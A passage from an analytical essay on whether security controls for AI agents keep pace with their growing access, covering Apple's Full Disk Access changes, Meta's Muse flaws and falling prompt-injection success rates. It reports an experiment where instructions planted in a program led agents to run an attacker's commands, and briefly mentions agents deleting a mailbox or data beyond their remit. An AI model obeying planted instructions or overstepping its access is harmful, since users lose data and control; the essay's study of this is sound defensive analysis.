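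A notice is only a promise, and most people don't run test versions, so neither counts if the timing measure is applied strictly. The lag is then more than 91 days, and at most 114 if Apple releases the update by the end of December, as expected.

But September 8 is a debatable starting date. Muse ran only in Meta's cloud that day, and its Mac app came nine days later. On the other hand, OpenAI's Messages plugin had needed Full Disk Access since August 20. MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026) connects Apple's notice with OpenAI's always-on Dots assistant as well as with Muse. OpenClaw, which has whatever access its user's account allows, was already worrying security companies in the winter. The Frontier Model Forum cites a January 29, 2026, warning from one of them, Palo Alto Networks, that OpenClaw might signal the next AI security crisis.

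| Days counted from | To Apple's notice | To the first test version | To the release candidate | To public release, if by December 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse's Mac app, September 17 | 15 | 60 | 81 | At most 105 |
| Muse's launch, September 8 | 24 | 69 | 90 | At most 114 |
| OpenAI's Messages plugin, August 20 | 43 | 88 | 109 | At most 133 |
| The OpenClaw warning, January 29 | 246 | 291 | 312 | At most 336 |

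Apple's response took either about three months or most of a year. A harsh critic could start the count even earlier, because apps were collecting Full Disk Access for all sorts of reasons well before agents arrived. Apple's notice presents it as a permission for backup apps, a description Voorhees (2026) calls "nonsense" in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*. Only a handful of the apps with the permission on his Mac make backups. The others include a newsreader, an app launcher and an American football game from Apple's games service.

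The right starting date depends on what the reviewer wants to predict. Counting from September measures how fast Apple reacts once a mass-market product causes complaints, and three months is quick for a change that affects so many unrelated apps. Counting from January measures how fast Apple acts on a warning, though it may have been working on the change for part of that time, and macOS 27 had already stopped apps with Full Disk Access from editing their own permissions. The longer count seems more relevant to whether limits will be ready before the next kind of access, because it includes the months when the danger was public and the limit didn't exist.

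### Why the Muse flaw took a day

How quickly Meta fixed the Muse flaw also depends on when the count starts. Meta fixed it within a day of Wardle's publication but about five days after shipping the app that contained it. The cloud flaws that the security company NebuSec demonstrated on November 20 may have been open much longer, up to 73 days if they were present at launch. NebuSec says Meta had fixed them by then.

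Even five days is far less than three months, mostly because the fixes involved different kinds of work. Meta removed one setting from its own app. Apple had to redesign a permission that backup programs, launchers and spam filters all rely on, then give their developers time to adapt. Meta's speed is good evidence of how it will handle the next bug that someone publishes with working attack code, but little evidence of how long a weakness in the design would last. An average of the two times would not be a good estimate for either kind of fix.

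Controls sometimes arrive before access or at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum cites work from April 2024 on training models to rank a user's instructions above those in outside text, which came six months before Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. Microsoft gave its Windows agents a separate account from the start. In other cases, even guidance took a long time. The US National Security Agency published guidance on using the Model Context Protocol securely about 18 months after Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024.

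### How many agents a limit reaches

The AI Agent Index found a documented sandbox for 9 of its 30 agents at the end of 2025. The share of users with a sandboxed agent could have been more than half if those nine had most of the users, or less than 30% if they were niche products. Nobody has published the user numbers needed to calculate this share.

Apple's new permissions have the opposite problem. In principle they cover every agent on an updated Mac, even if its developer did nothing, but permissions that users granted earlier stay in force, according to Apple's announcement, which Tsai reproduces. Suppose 1,000 people have given an agent Full Disk Access by the time macOS 27.3 comes out, 700 of them install the update within a few months, and 100 of those replace the old permission with a choice of folders. The new limit is then available to 70% of the original group but protects only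 10%. These numbers are invented, but a large gap seems likely because people who granted full access in September will not see a new prompt.

Several of the worst failures in 2026 occurred because existing controls were not applied, including OpenAI's unmonitored security tests and the deletion of PocketOS's data with an unrestricted key. The Singapore Consensus argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, getting people to use the controls they have would help more than inventing better ones.

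Agents can also increase what controls need to cover. According to Columbus, Muse can write its own connectors for services that have a programming interface or a command-line tool. An employer that has checked every connector on Meta's list could therefore miss one that Muse wrote itself. In a VentureBeat test, Muse added a row of sales data to a live Google spreadsheet nine seconds after it was asked. The test used a personal account, so it doesn't show whether a company's controls would have detected the change.

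### Whether failures fall faster than use grows

The strength measure for hidden instructions can use the same formula as the one for automatic approval, N × b × m, where N is the number of items agents read, b is the share of those items that are hostile, and m is the share of hostile items that succeed.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents read a million emails and web pages from strangers each month, one in 10,000 contains an attack, and 5% of attacks succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 5 a month. If developers cut the success rate to 1% but agents read ten times as much, the expected number doubles to 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10 a month, even though each attack is only a fifth as likely to succeed.

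Whether this counts as keeping pace depends on whether one measures an individual's risk or the total number of cases. A person who uses an agent as much as before faces 80% less risk, but a bank, a regulator or a police force sees twice as many cases. The individual gets the full reduction only if her use doesn't grow, and developers hope it will. If her own agent also reads ten times as much, her expected number of hijackings doubles too.

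To keep the number of successful attacks from rising, the success rate has to fall by the same factor that use grows by, if the share of hostile items stays constant. If attackers also become twice as active because agents are now worth attacking, the success rate has to fall by twice that factor.

When a Claude model controlled a screen with safeguards on, attackers eventually succeeded in 8 of 14 scenarios in February 2026 and in 2 of 14 in September, in what was probably the same test. Successes therefore fell to a quarter in seven months. If use grew as fast as the revenue figure in the Singapore Consensus, which rose fivefold in a year, it would have reached about 2.6 times its starting level over the same period. Multiplying the two changes gives 0.64, so expected successes would have fallen by about a third, and controls would have improved faster than use grew.

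This result deserves little weight. Fourteen scenarios is a very small sample, and the share of scenarios that eventually break isn't the success rate of a single attack. Revenue is also a poor proxy for the amount of hostile text that agents read. Agent use may well have grown faster than the rest of the business, and growth above fourfold over the seven months would reverse the result.

The attacker matters even more. In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini models attacking themselves, the early fall in the attack success rate from 83% to 18% would offset more than fourfold growth in use. Growth of about 40% would cancel out the later fall from 18% to 13%. Muse's downloads grew by more than that between its first and second months, even on the lowest plausible count.

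The formula also ignores severity, which is probably its biggest fault for this subject. In early 2025 a hijacked OpenAI agent had a browser on OpenAI's servers. In late 2026 it might have the user's texts, mail and files. Nobody has measured how much more a typical hijacking now exposes, but if we guess three times as much, expected damage can rise while expected successes fall. In the calculation with Claude's figures, expected damage would nearly double (0.64 × 3 ≈ 1.9) despite the same improvement.

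### Who thinks controls are keeping pace

AI Now, a research institute that is often critical of the industry, doesn't think better controls will solve the problem. It recommends against using any agent that takes in untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, including the computer it runs on. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted open-source program for security problems, a use that developers advertise. Instructions planted in the program got the agent to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, and the existing safeguards didn't prevent it.

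AI Now's reasons are that models can't separate data from instructions, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warns, and that people stop paying attention to approval prompts, as they did in Anthropic's experiment.

This argument doesn't depend on pace, because if the weakness is permanent, faster or more widespread fixes will still leave a way in. But one working attack shows only that an agent can fail, not how often it does, so we can't use it to judge whether defences are getting stronger. Controls outside the model may also contain a weakness within it, as mostly happened when Zhu and colleagues cut off the network. AI Now accepts that organisations can reduce the risk by limiting what agents do on their own, but doubts they can eliminate it.

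The disagreement is over the word "fully." The advice seems right for power grids and intelligence agencies, AI Now's main concern, because one successful attack there may be intolerable. Applied literally to the freelance designer, it would rule out even an agent that sorts her mail but has no browser and cannot send messages, which seems too strict.

The Singapore Consensus is more moderate. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all writing in a personal capacity. It states that capabilities, deployment and revenues are "rising faster than our ability to measure and manage risks". It also reports that rules for governing agents are only beginning to appear and that the practices it recommends vary a lot in maturity.

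This claim is best supported on coverage, for the reasons already given, and reasonably well supported on timing. It is hard to test on strength, partly because the document says the ability to measure is also lagging. The document dates from July 2026, before Muse launched and the newest models' results came out, so it misses later developments in both access and controls.

The Singapore Consensus also describes uncertainty about safety as a barrier to adoption. If this uncertainty strongly limited adoption, controls would tend to keep pace with access without anyone's intervention. It may deter companies, which can ask for evidence before they buy, but Muse's growth suggests that it deters consumers less. People abroad kept downloading Muse in large numbers after two security flaws were published and shared chats leaked, and by early December new users were more likely to keep using it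 than those who had installed it in September.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says security solutions "strive to keep pace," which seems to concede that they lag, but the statement is vague and gives no figure. The Forum's reasons are more specific. Existing security frameworks predate agents, and many problems still lack a standard test.

One remedy the Forum discusses is granting each permission only when a task needs it and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. This would greatly reduce exposure, since an abandoned agent would hold no permissions. But the Forum points out that it works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Those jobs are what make an always-on agent worth having, so the remedy would make agents less useful where developers are competing hardest.

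Developers who think their controls are keeping up mostly cite falling attack rates. They have the best data in this debate, and the improvement on repeated tests is large and real. This improvement counters AI Now's suggestion that existing safeguards will simply fail. It is also the right evidence for users choosing between this year's model and last year's, because they should care about the risk per task.

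A lower hijacking rate doesn't establish that failures are falling overall or show how many users are protected. A very low rate for the newest Claude model doesn't protect someone who runs OpenClaw with a cheap model that falls to nearly every attack. It also doesn't help when an agent deletes a mailbox without any attacker involved.

To show that their controls are keeping pace in strength, developers would also have to publish how many people have granted each kind of access, how much outside text their agents read, and how many hijackings and oversteps they have confirmed. Anthropic published something similar for its security tests when it reported six bad runs out of 141,006. A similar figure for agents in ordinary use, updated every few months by the same method, would be more useful than another attack rate.
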